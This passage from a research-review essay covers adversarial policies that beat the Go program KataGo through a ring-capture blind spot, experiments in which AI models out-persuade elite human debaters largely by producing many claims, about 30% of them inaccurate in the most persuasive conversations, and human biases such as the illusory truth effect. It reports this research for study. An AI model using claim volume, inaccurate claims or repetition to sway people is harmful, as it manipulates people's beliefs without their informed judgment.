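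In another task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols, and people made nearly 25% more mistakes than with a random order. The last task was a ten-round investment game. The player decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, the amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible and another to leave both sides with similar amounts, and each moved the outcome toward its training goal.

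Each adversary worked on new people, so the exploits transferred from the model to humans in general. But people made these choices quickly and for small stakes. In the task with the squares, a full record of both squares' rewards could have helped them escape the bias by showing that the totals were equal. They could not have worked this out by thinking longer about their own rewards, because the adversary controlled which rewards they saw.

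### Go programs that calculate for longer

Board games offer a way to test slow calculation, because a program can examine more continuations before each move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses this information to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

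In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, but only when KataGo used little or no search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely, so they trained another adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo.

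The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human amateurs easily beat this adversary, so it wins by exploiting a specific blind spot, not by playing Go well. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited that blind spot in about three years of KataGo's public use.

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. At 4,096 visits it lost 97% of games, and at 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, it still lost 72%. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. Unless the search goes deep enough to reach the capture, it can keep producing the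 same wrong evaluation.

KataGo's developer then started some of its training games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but won again after further training, using a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the weakness.

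| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
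| Program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows with different programs also involve different adversaries, so they can't be used to rank the defences exactly. Every defence blocked the attacks it had trained on, but new searches found attacks that beat each one. The program from May 2024 had more than twice as much defensive training as the one from May 2023, yet a new adversary beat it more than half the time. Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from the way these programs learn. A program that practises only against itself never plays an opponent that finds the moves it overlooks.

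The defences did make search more valuable. One adversary trained with relatively little computing power beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits took several times as much computing power to train. Defensive training and longer calculation together can therefore greatly increase the computing power needed to find an exploit, though neither was enough to rule one out.

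As of October 2026, these results seem to be the latest published test of the ring defences. KataGo networks released since that test may be harder to beat, but finding out would require a new search against them.

### What the targets could not do

KataGo's extra search is most like a person going over an argument again alone, using the same sense of what is plausible each time. The Go results suggest that this can help a little without correcting the original mistake. But KataGo's network stayed fixed while it played, so it would lose to the same trick in its thousandth game. A person who lost that way would probably be more careful with rings in the next game. Even novices can easily learn the defence once someone explains it, whereas KataGo needed very many practice positions and still did not learn the general idea.

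General ideas also help attackers, because someone who understands why an exploit works can adapt it to new opponents. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Then one of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and worked out the trick. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way. Someone who understood why an argument misled one audience might likewise be able to adapt it to mislead another.

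None of the targets in these experiments could ask for reasons. People choosing between squares couldn't ask why one had stopped giving rewards, and KataGo couldn't ask why its opponent was playing such odd moves. An answer would have given them more to consider than their own first judgement, although an opponent could also have given misleading reasons.

KataGo also had no way to consult anyone else. Even an amateur could have seen that its ring of stones was in danger, and a warning would have saved many of the games it lost. But KataGo's own estimates would have given it little reason to seek advice. For most of a typical game it put its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

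## What makes the most persuasive arguments persuasive, and how strong they are

Unlike KataGo, a person in a conversation can ask for reasons and raise objections. Two large sets of experiments, both involving researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, have measured how much arguments change people's views in such conversations. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did much of the arguing. A model can write as many different arguments as researchers want, which lets them look for what the more persuasive ones have in common. The main results describe people's views right after a conversation of about ten minutes, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

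### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The effect of a conversation is how much higher average agreement was afterwards among those who had one than in a control group, in percentage points (pp).

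The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. Conversation was more persuasive than text. Reading 200 words by the model GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking with it moved them by 3.6 points more.

Each model received one of eight sets of instructions at random. The models moved people by 8.3 percentage points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points, the best result of the eight, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out their views at length before arguing worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

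Hackenburg and colleagues used another model to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 percentage points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had already prepared for public use.

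Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. On that trend, a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart.

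The researchers also tried a simple kind of search. They trained a second program, called a reward model, on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of models whose usual effect was 7.3 points. It added only 0.63 points for the companies' models, perhaps because their replies were too similar to give the reward model much choice.

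In the experiment where the reward model helped most, it raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 percentage points each, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else about the replies, such as which claims they made or how well they answered the listener.

Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 pp on average, and people who had initially disagreed by 26.1 pp. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 across the experiments. About 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the experiments.

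### AI against champion debaters

These experiments compared models with one another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people who had good reasons to try hard. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text and weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

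The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Other persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm and the top performers in an online persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people.

| Persuaders | Number of people | Average effect (pp) |
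|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the online tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 12.9 |

AI's effect was about 55% larger than the elite debaters'. That ratio is within the range of the red rod's advantage over the model gull's head in the two experiments where the rod clearly did better. AI's arguments were still far from irresistible. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after a quarter of an hour with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. Most of the average effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

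The difference also appeared in an experiment where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity.

Training with the AI did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against it, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, up from about 3 to about 4.6. But in a direct comparison, the gain in persuasiveness was 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

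Shortening the AI's messages and slowing it down had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about human length and made it wait about as long as a debater would, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, which left it level with the coached debaters.

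The AI's advantage therefore depended on producing a lot of text quickly. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, it is unclear which mattered more. Participants' ratings suggest that information was important. The restricted AI scored about 12 points lower on argument strength and on how much people felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable the conversation was and how well people felt understood.

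The rules may have made AI's advantage over people larger than it would be in ordinary life. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the participants and communicated only by text. A friend, or a good speaker in the same room, might do better.

### Whether the number of claims works as a cue

If people respond to the number of claims the way gull chicks respond to the striped rod, false claims should persuade them too.

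Several results in the 2026 experiments fit that prediction. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly to persuasion, and to people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

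The difference between 89% and 75% is weak evidence by itself. With only 13 averages to compare, a few unusual conditions could change either figure, and persuaders who make more claims usually make more accurate ones too. The results for suspicion and learning are more worrying, because they suggest that people couldn't tell good information from bad during the conversation.

Still, relying on the number of claims might not be a mistake. Few people could check dozens of claims in a short conversation, and 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, so someone who assumed that a well-informed partner was usually telling the truth would usually have been right. The cue becomes dangerous when a persuader can keep the number of claims high while letting their accuracy fall. This happened to some extent in the most persuasive conversations in 2025.

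Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether lying helped. A model told to use made-up information was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion beyond what the total number of claims predicted. So false claims seem to be no more persuasive than true ones, though they only need to be about as persuasive to exploit human reasoning.

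Using more claims could also work for a good reason, since it raises the chance of including one that rightly matters to a particular listener. If each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to them, the chance that at least one will is 14% with 3 claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37. A listener persuaded this way is responding to a fact they had been missing, not to the number of claims. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues listed this as one of three possible explanations that their data can't separate. The other two were that each claim adds a little and that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

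An experiment might show whether people are persuaded by the number of claims in an argument or by a single claim that matters. Researchers could add claims that are true but barely relevant, or that repeat an earlier point in different words. This padding should make the argument more persuasive if people respond to the number of claims, and should make little difference if they respond to one that matters.

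An advocate can mislead people by selecting among relevant and accurate claims, which is how paltering works. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked people whether the US should raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Models then argued against each person's answer and, on average, moved both supporters and opponents towards the other side. Since an advocate could find plenty of claims for either side, a listener can learn little about which side is right from the number of claims. But these shifts don't prove that people responded badly, because those on each side may have been missing good arguments from the other.

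The same experiments give reason to doubt that information is always what persuades. Chen and colleagues told some models to rely heavily on facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive, but it cut the increase in people taking GPT-5's side from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive. The feature most strongly linked to persuasion was urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, although models may have done this more when the listener already seemed to agree. Conversations in which models rebutted the listener more were less persuasive, perhaps because models did this most with people who resisted.

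The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the results with debaters. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, yet they were equally persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or fitted them better to the conversation.

One condition for exploiting a cue is that it can be exaggerated with little effort. This is the easiest condition to establish, since a model can write 37 claims almost as easily as three. Listeners' response also keeps rising as the number of claims goes well past what a person can type. The two sets of experiments don't settle whether listeners rely on the number of claims instead of judging the case. Their questions were about policy, so there was no independent check on whether the arguments' conclusions were right. Experiments in which AI argues for false conspiracy theories are a more direct test.

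### Whether AI was an unusually good draw

AI may resemble an exceptionally gifted debater, whom researchers would eventually find if they tested enough people. Or it may have been persuading under conditions that no debater could match.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two studies, which gave 318 estimates, counting coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, compared with an estimated average of 13.9 percentage points for AI in this analysis.

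To see how surprising that is, suppose that debaters' true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 8.3 pp and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.7 pp. The best of 318 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.9 spreads above the average, so the best debater should reach

8.3 + 2.9 × 0.7 ≈ 10.3 pp

AI's 13.9 percentage points is eight standard deviations above the average. On these assumptions, you would not expect to find a debater that persuasive even if you tested everyone who has ever lived.

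The figures of 8.3 and 13.9 come from different statistical models. In the model where debaters are at 8.3 pp, AI is at about 12.9 pp, which is 6.6 spreads higher. The chance of a debater being as good as AI would still be about one in 40 billion.

The spread of 0.7 pp is a more serious weakness. The researchers' estimate of the spread among elite debaters was zero, so they used an average across all the groups instead. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck. The top performers from the online tournament seem to have varied more. The researchers calculated that a new person from that group would have a 0.09% chance of beating AI, which implies a spread of roughly 2 pp.

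If the debaters' true spread were also 2 pp, the best of 318 should reach about 14.1 pp, slightly above AI. The best human estimate of 9.9 pp doesn't rule this out, because the method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average to allow for luck. Changing the assumed spread from one plausible value to another can therefore turn an overwhelming result into a nearly uninformative one.

Slowing the AI down provides better evidence. If it were just a more gifted debater, it should still have had an advantage when writing at human speed, but it lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. Its lead came more from changed conditions than from exceptional talent within the human range. Similarly, a search among unusually attractive gulls would not have turned up Ross-Smith's rod.

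### Whether the response levels off

There is more room for an exploit if persuasion keeps rising with the number of claims than if it soon levels off. The 2026 experiments modeled persuasion on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion.

Comparing the slowed and unslowed AI gives a rough estimate of that amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with a gain of 4.2 pp, or 2.6 pp per doubling. Each extra claim was therefore worth about 0.17 pp on average between 12 and 37 claims, and would be worth about 0.07 pp between 37 and 74. To gain another 10 pp, the AI would need about 540 claims, or about 28,000 words at its usual rate, which few people would read in full.

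These figures are based on attributing the whole effect of slowing the AI to its claims and extending the trend far beyond the data. But it is clear enough that adding claims can keep helping, though by less and less. In the short term, making an argument much more persuasive will probably require something other than adding facts.

The gains from larger models follow the same pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a straight line against the logarithm of computing power predicted persuasiveness at least as well as a more flexible curve. If that line continued, doubling the 10.6 pp effect of a leading 2025 model would take nearly five million times as much computing power. Among the companies' own models, size had no reliable link with persuasiveness, so the trend may not apply to the models people mostly use.

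The 2026 debater paper cites Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020), who ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of message, sender or audience. Professional campaigns have had decades to improve their advertisements, so the small effects could reflect a different kind of limit, which is that political opinions are hard to move by any method.

But conversations with AI seem to be more persuasive than short videos and advertisements. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate raised support for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, AI shifted 13.6% of people to its side, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement from an earlier study. The conversations also took longer, so these results don't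 show that AI was more persuasive per minute. They do suggest that advertising is limited partly because advertisements are short and can't respond to what people say.

Any effect measured on a scale from 0 to 100 must eventually level off, because nobody can go above 100. Current effects average about 13 pp, well short of that limit. The experiments show that gains from particular methods are slowing, but they don't show whether some other method would do much better.

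### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

People who doubt that anyone could become vastly more persuasive than today's best persuaders often point to evolution. A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that skill at persuasion, unlike skill at mathematics, has long affected people's chances of having children. Human minds should therefore already be very good at persuasion, with little room for improvement. Selection has also favored skeptical listeners, since believing every clever talker would harm them.

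Persuasion may also be harder to keep improving at than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear result in every game. Someone who fails to persuade a stranger rarely learns why, and an approach that works on one audience may fail on the next. Success may depend more on finding the right people at the right moment than on saying exactly the right thing.

The evolutionary argument is strongest for the conditions in which people evolved. For nearly all of human history, persuaders worked from memory and at the speed of speech. The slowed AI and the coached debaters reached the same result under similar limits, as one would expect if skilled people were already close to the best performance possible under those limits. The match might also be a coincidence. The researchers asked the models to write shorter messages but did not train them to make those messages persuasive, so a search for persuasive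 short arguments might find better ones.

Evolution protects people much less once conditions change. Our ancestors never had to resist a speaker who could answer any objection in a second with 300 words of apparent facts, so, as with Staddon's giant eggs, there were no errors for selection to act against.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also describes a friend's argument that societies adapt. On this view, power works somewhat like an efficient market, because someone usually finds any easy way of gaining influence and others then learn to resist it. An attacker can suddenly take control of a secure computer, whereas people notice that something strange is going on and push back.

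The essay's author replies by citing Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who gained enormous power in societies where many people were trying to stop them. The author answers the objection that they were lucky by arguing that someone can wait for a crisis, or back many candidates and concentrate on those who make progress. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, which the author takes as a sign that they succeeded partly by design.

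These cases are poor evidence about arguments. All three men had armies or armed followers, and their opponents had reasons to give in other than being convinced. Their ambition doesn't show unusual skill either. If a million people plan to seize power and a few succeed by luck, those few will all have had ambitious plans. The cases do show that adaptation can come too late. Germans learned what was wrong with Hitler's claims only after a catastrophic war.

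People have tried only a small fraction of possible arguments, which is another reason to doubt that persuasiveness has a ceiling. But trying more arguments of the same sort increases persuasiveness slowly. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's possible replies follows a bell curve and the scoring is perfect. The best of 12 replies would then be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, the best of a thousand 3.2, and the best of a million 4.9, so going from 12 replies to a million would only triple the gain. With imperfect scoring the gain would be smaller, because a larger set also contains more replies that score higher than their persuasiveness warrants.

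Early attempts to train models directly on what persuades people have had mixed results. In Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 people read short political texts by models at different stages of training. The researchers first trained a small model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests. Training it next on persuasive arguments made its texts moderately more effective. A further stage, which taught it to prefer arguments that had changed more minds, added almost nothing. The 2025 experiments had roughly the opposite result, in that copying successful conversations didn't help but choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness did.

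None of these methods comes close to the search that beat KataGo, which received the result of every game it played. Without an equally quick and accurate measure of whether people are convinced, a search may not reach most untried arguments, however persuasive they might be.

Whether a society adapts depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and inaccurate claims in the debater experiments did little to alert participants. Knowing the source may not help much either. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited evidence that labelling messages as AI-written had not made them less persuasive.

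If an advocate's advantage comes from how much it can say, people can limit the amount and may not need to spot the false claims. A listener could ask for the three strongest claims and ignore the rest until they had checked those three. Debating chambers and courts do something similar when they give both sides the same time to speak. Such limits would be little use against a short argument that could exploit human reasoning by itself, but neither set of experiments found one.

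## What time does to an argument's hold

A few persuasion researchers have followed up with their participants weeks or months later, and their results seem to depend heavily on the subject of the argument.

### How much persuasion remains

In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their views again a month after they had talked about politics with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

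In a longer follow-up to the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings in September 2026 from 2,782 people, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

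The effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If people lost 60% of it every month, 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. AI's remaining 1.9 points are about 15% of the original effect, though the true figure could be as low as 0.4 points. The comparison is also rough because the two studies used different models and issues. But it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

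If people kept 15% of their change of mind on average, that could mean that everyone kept about 15% of it, or that about 15% of people kept all of it and the rest kept none. The second possibility would matter more in a population that reflects, because lasting converts can accumulate there. To tell which is right, researchers would need to follow up with the same people several times, since anyone's ratings vary somewhat from month to month.

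### Conversations that had a lasting effect

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that persuasion by an AI hardly faded over time. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group chatted with it about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

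In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in the control group. Costello and colleagues measured belief again ten days and two months later and found no significant change from the level just after the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the reduction would be 12.7 points. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell slightly and was still lower after two months.

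The longer delay in the 2026 study can't fully explain the contrast, because political persuasion had already lost more than half its effect after one month. Costello and colleagues think the effect they found lasted because people had thought seriously about the evidence. That fits a long-standing theory in psychology that careful thought changes minds for longer than superficial cues do. But the political conversations were also full of facts and evidence, and were at least as long.

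Another possible explanation is that the AI rebutted the particular reasons people had given for their belief. Suppose someone thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. If they learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, they lose that reason for their belief, and they may not go back to it even if they forget the details. Someone who hears a new argument for a policy still has all their old reasons against it, and may return to their old view once they forget the argument. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

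The effect may have lasted because the AI was right, which would be reassuring. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and their belief did not measurably fall. But that group is very small, and the AI may have argued less firmly against something true. If careful thought makes a change of mind last, a false argument that gets people to think hard could have an equally lasting effect. Costello and colleagues leave open whether AI can argue as effectively for false conclusions as for true ones.

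### Forgetting an argument and rejecting it

Suppose an AI persuades someone to support a policy they opposed, and ten months later they oppose it again. They may have forgotten the argument, or they may have thought it over and rejected it. Only rejecting it protects them, because someone who has forgotten the argument may be just as easy to persuade next time.

Suppose each conversation moves people by 12.9 points and 60% of the accumulated effect fades every month. With one conversation a month, the effect would eventually level off at about 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. If people had rejected the argument instead, later conversations would add much less. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

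An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by presenting the argument again after its effect has faded. Researchers would show a one-page summary to some of the people who had already discussed the argument and to others who had never heard it.

| Group | Expected result if people forgot | Expected result if people rejected the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the argument months ago, now reads something unrelated | Little or no shift | Little or no shift |
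| Heard the argument months ago, now reads the summary | At least as large a shift as in newcomers | A smaller shift than in newcomers |
| Newcomers, who read the summary for the first time | The shift to compare with | The shift to compare with |

A small shift in the second group could also come from boredom, much as Tinbergen's chicks lost interest in red after seeing it too often. Having another group read a different argument for the same conclusion could test this. People who had found a flaw in the first argument should still be open to the second, while those tired of the subject would probably resist both.

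The researchers should also use questions whose answers can be checked independently, and include both sound and flawed arguments. If people rejected the sound arguments as often as the flawed ones after reconsidering, then reconsidering would make them harder to persuade but no better at judging arguments.

The existing follow-ups give only indirect evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that AI's long, rapid messages might have left people less time to think of objections than the shorter messages from human persuaders. If so, AI's effect should have faded faster, but it lasted at least as well, in proportion to its initial size, as the human persuaders' effect. This evidence is weak because the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to measure well.

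### Hearing the same claim again

Time can also strengthen an argument's hold if people keep hearing its premises. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments on this, by Hasher and colleagues. People judged how likely various statements were to be true, including false ones such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". When they judged statements again two and four weeks later, they rated those they had seen before as more likely to be true than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

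Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the published record. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones.

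The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If so, ease is a cue that repetition can exaggerate with little effort. Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew. They proposed that when a statement feels easy to take in, people call it true without consulting their knowledge. The rival account is that people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they find nothing relevant.

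The two accounts make very different predictions about known falsehoods. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that the statement feels easy enough to accept, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance that they call a false statement true is then

ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)(F + (1 − F)G)

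Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of recalling that a claim is false and, with neither knowledge nor ease to go on, a 50% chance of guessing that it's true. Repetition raises the chance that the reader accepts the claim because it feels easy to process from 10% to 20%. If the reader relies on ease before checking memory, the overall chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 14.5% to 24%, compared with a rise from 5.5% to 6% if the reader checks memory first.

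*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed earlier data with refined versions of both models and found that they performed about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to tell the models apart, favoured the model in which knowledge comes first. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements. So firm knowledge probably protects people more than the 2015 result suggested. People are more vulnerable when they don't know the answer, which is common with difficult questions.

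The effect has other limits. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that familiarity fades, so the usual explanation predicts a weaker effect after a long gap. In the combined studies, the size of the effect depended partly on what people did when they first saw a statement, and Ye and colleagues suggest asking them to judge its truth at that point. *Illusory implications* describes theories on which repetition makes a statement feel truer, and so raises its rating, without changing what people believe.

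Even a small effect could matter in a long deliberation, where people keep returning to the same few arguments. Critics usually have to restate an argument to answer it. After enough repetition, a doubtful premise may start to feel like common knowledge, and any argument that uses it will look stronger without any new evidence.

### Persuaders who learn, and small steps

A persuader who talks to the same person for years can learn from each failure. If the listener objects that a policy would cost too much, the next version of the argument can begin by addressing the cost. The new version is suspicious if the objection was sound and the change only makes it harder to notice. Changing an argument in response to objections isn't suspicious in itself, because honest inquiry improves arguments the same way.

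There is little evidence so far that tailoring an argument to the listener helps much. Information about the listener barely helped the models in the 2025 experiments, but they had only one conversation with each person, so they couldn't adapt over time to what worked. Listeners also learn over time, and after several attempts may start to wonder why this persuader always reaches the same conclusion.

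A patient persuader can also divide a large change into small ones. Someone who would reject a conclusion outright may accept a small step towards it, then another. If they compare each step only with their current view, they can end up accepting the conclusion they would have rejected at the start.

A population's values can change greatly over time without any persuader. If each generation keeps 90% of its parents' values and replaces the rest, only about 12% of the original values remain after twenty generations, even though each generation changes only modestly.

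People can reason well and still reach a conclusion they would have rejected at the start. Kant would presumably have rejected today's views on women and race, which developed through many small changes. A better test is whether accepting the conclusion depends on the order of the steps. If good reasons support it, newcomers should be able to consider all of them at once, in any order, and find them convincing. If only people who took the steps in a certain order accept the conclusion, the order is part of what persuaded them.

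### Philosophers asked to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read a pair of moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

A later experiment tested reflection under more favorable conditions. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which killing one person would save five from a runaway boxcar. In one case, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills someone. In the other, some participants read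 about pushing a man into the boxcar's path, and others read about dropping him there through a trapdoor.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and could take as long as they liked. They typically spent about 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other half.

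The order of the cases strongly influenced participants' judgments. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 when they saw it first, but 4.2 when they had just judged one of the other cases. When the switch came first, 24% rated pushing the man and flipping the switch as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push came first. Participants seem to have adjusted their judgment of the switch to match the one they had already made. The effect was about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers, and with and without the instruction to reflect.

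The experiment also included a well-known test of wording. Participants chose between a programme that would save a fixed number of people from a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Reflection again made no detectable difference, nor did familiarity with this kind of problem or a stable opinion about it beforehand. The order of the boxcar cases seemed to matter even more to philosophers who specialised in ethics than to other philosophers, but that difference could have been due to chance.

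One reply is that the philosophers were responding sensibly to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than the experimenters intended. But when participants saw a second problem with the opposite wording, their answers to it moved towards the answers people gave to the first problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that if Mandel's explanation were right, the wording should have had the same effect both times. They also think experts would have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

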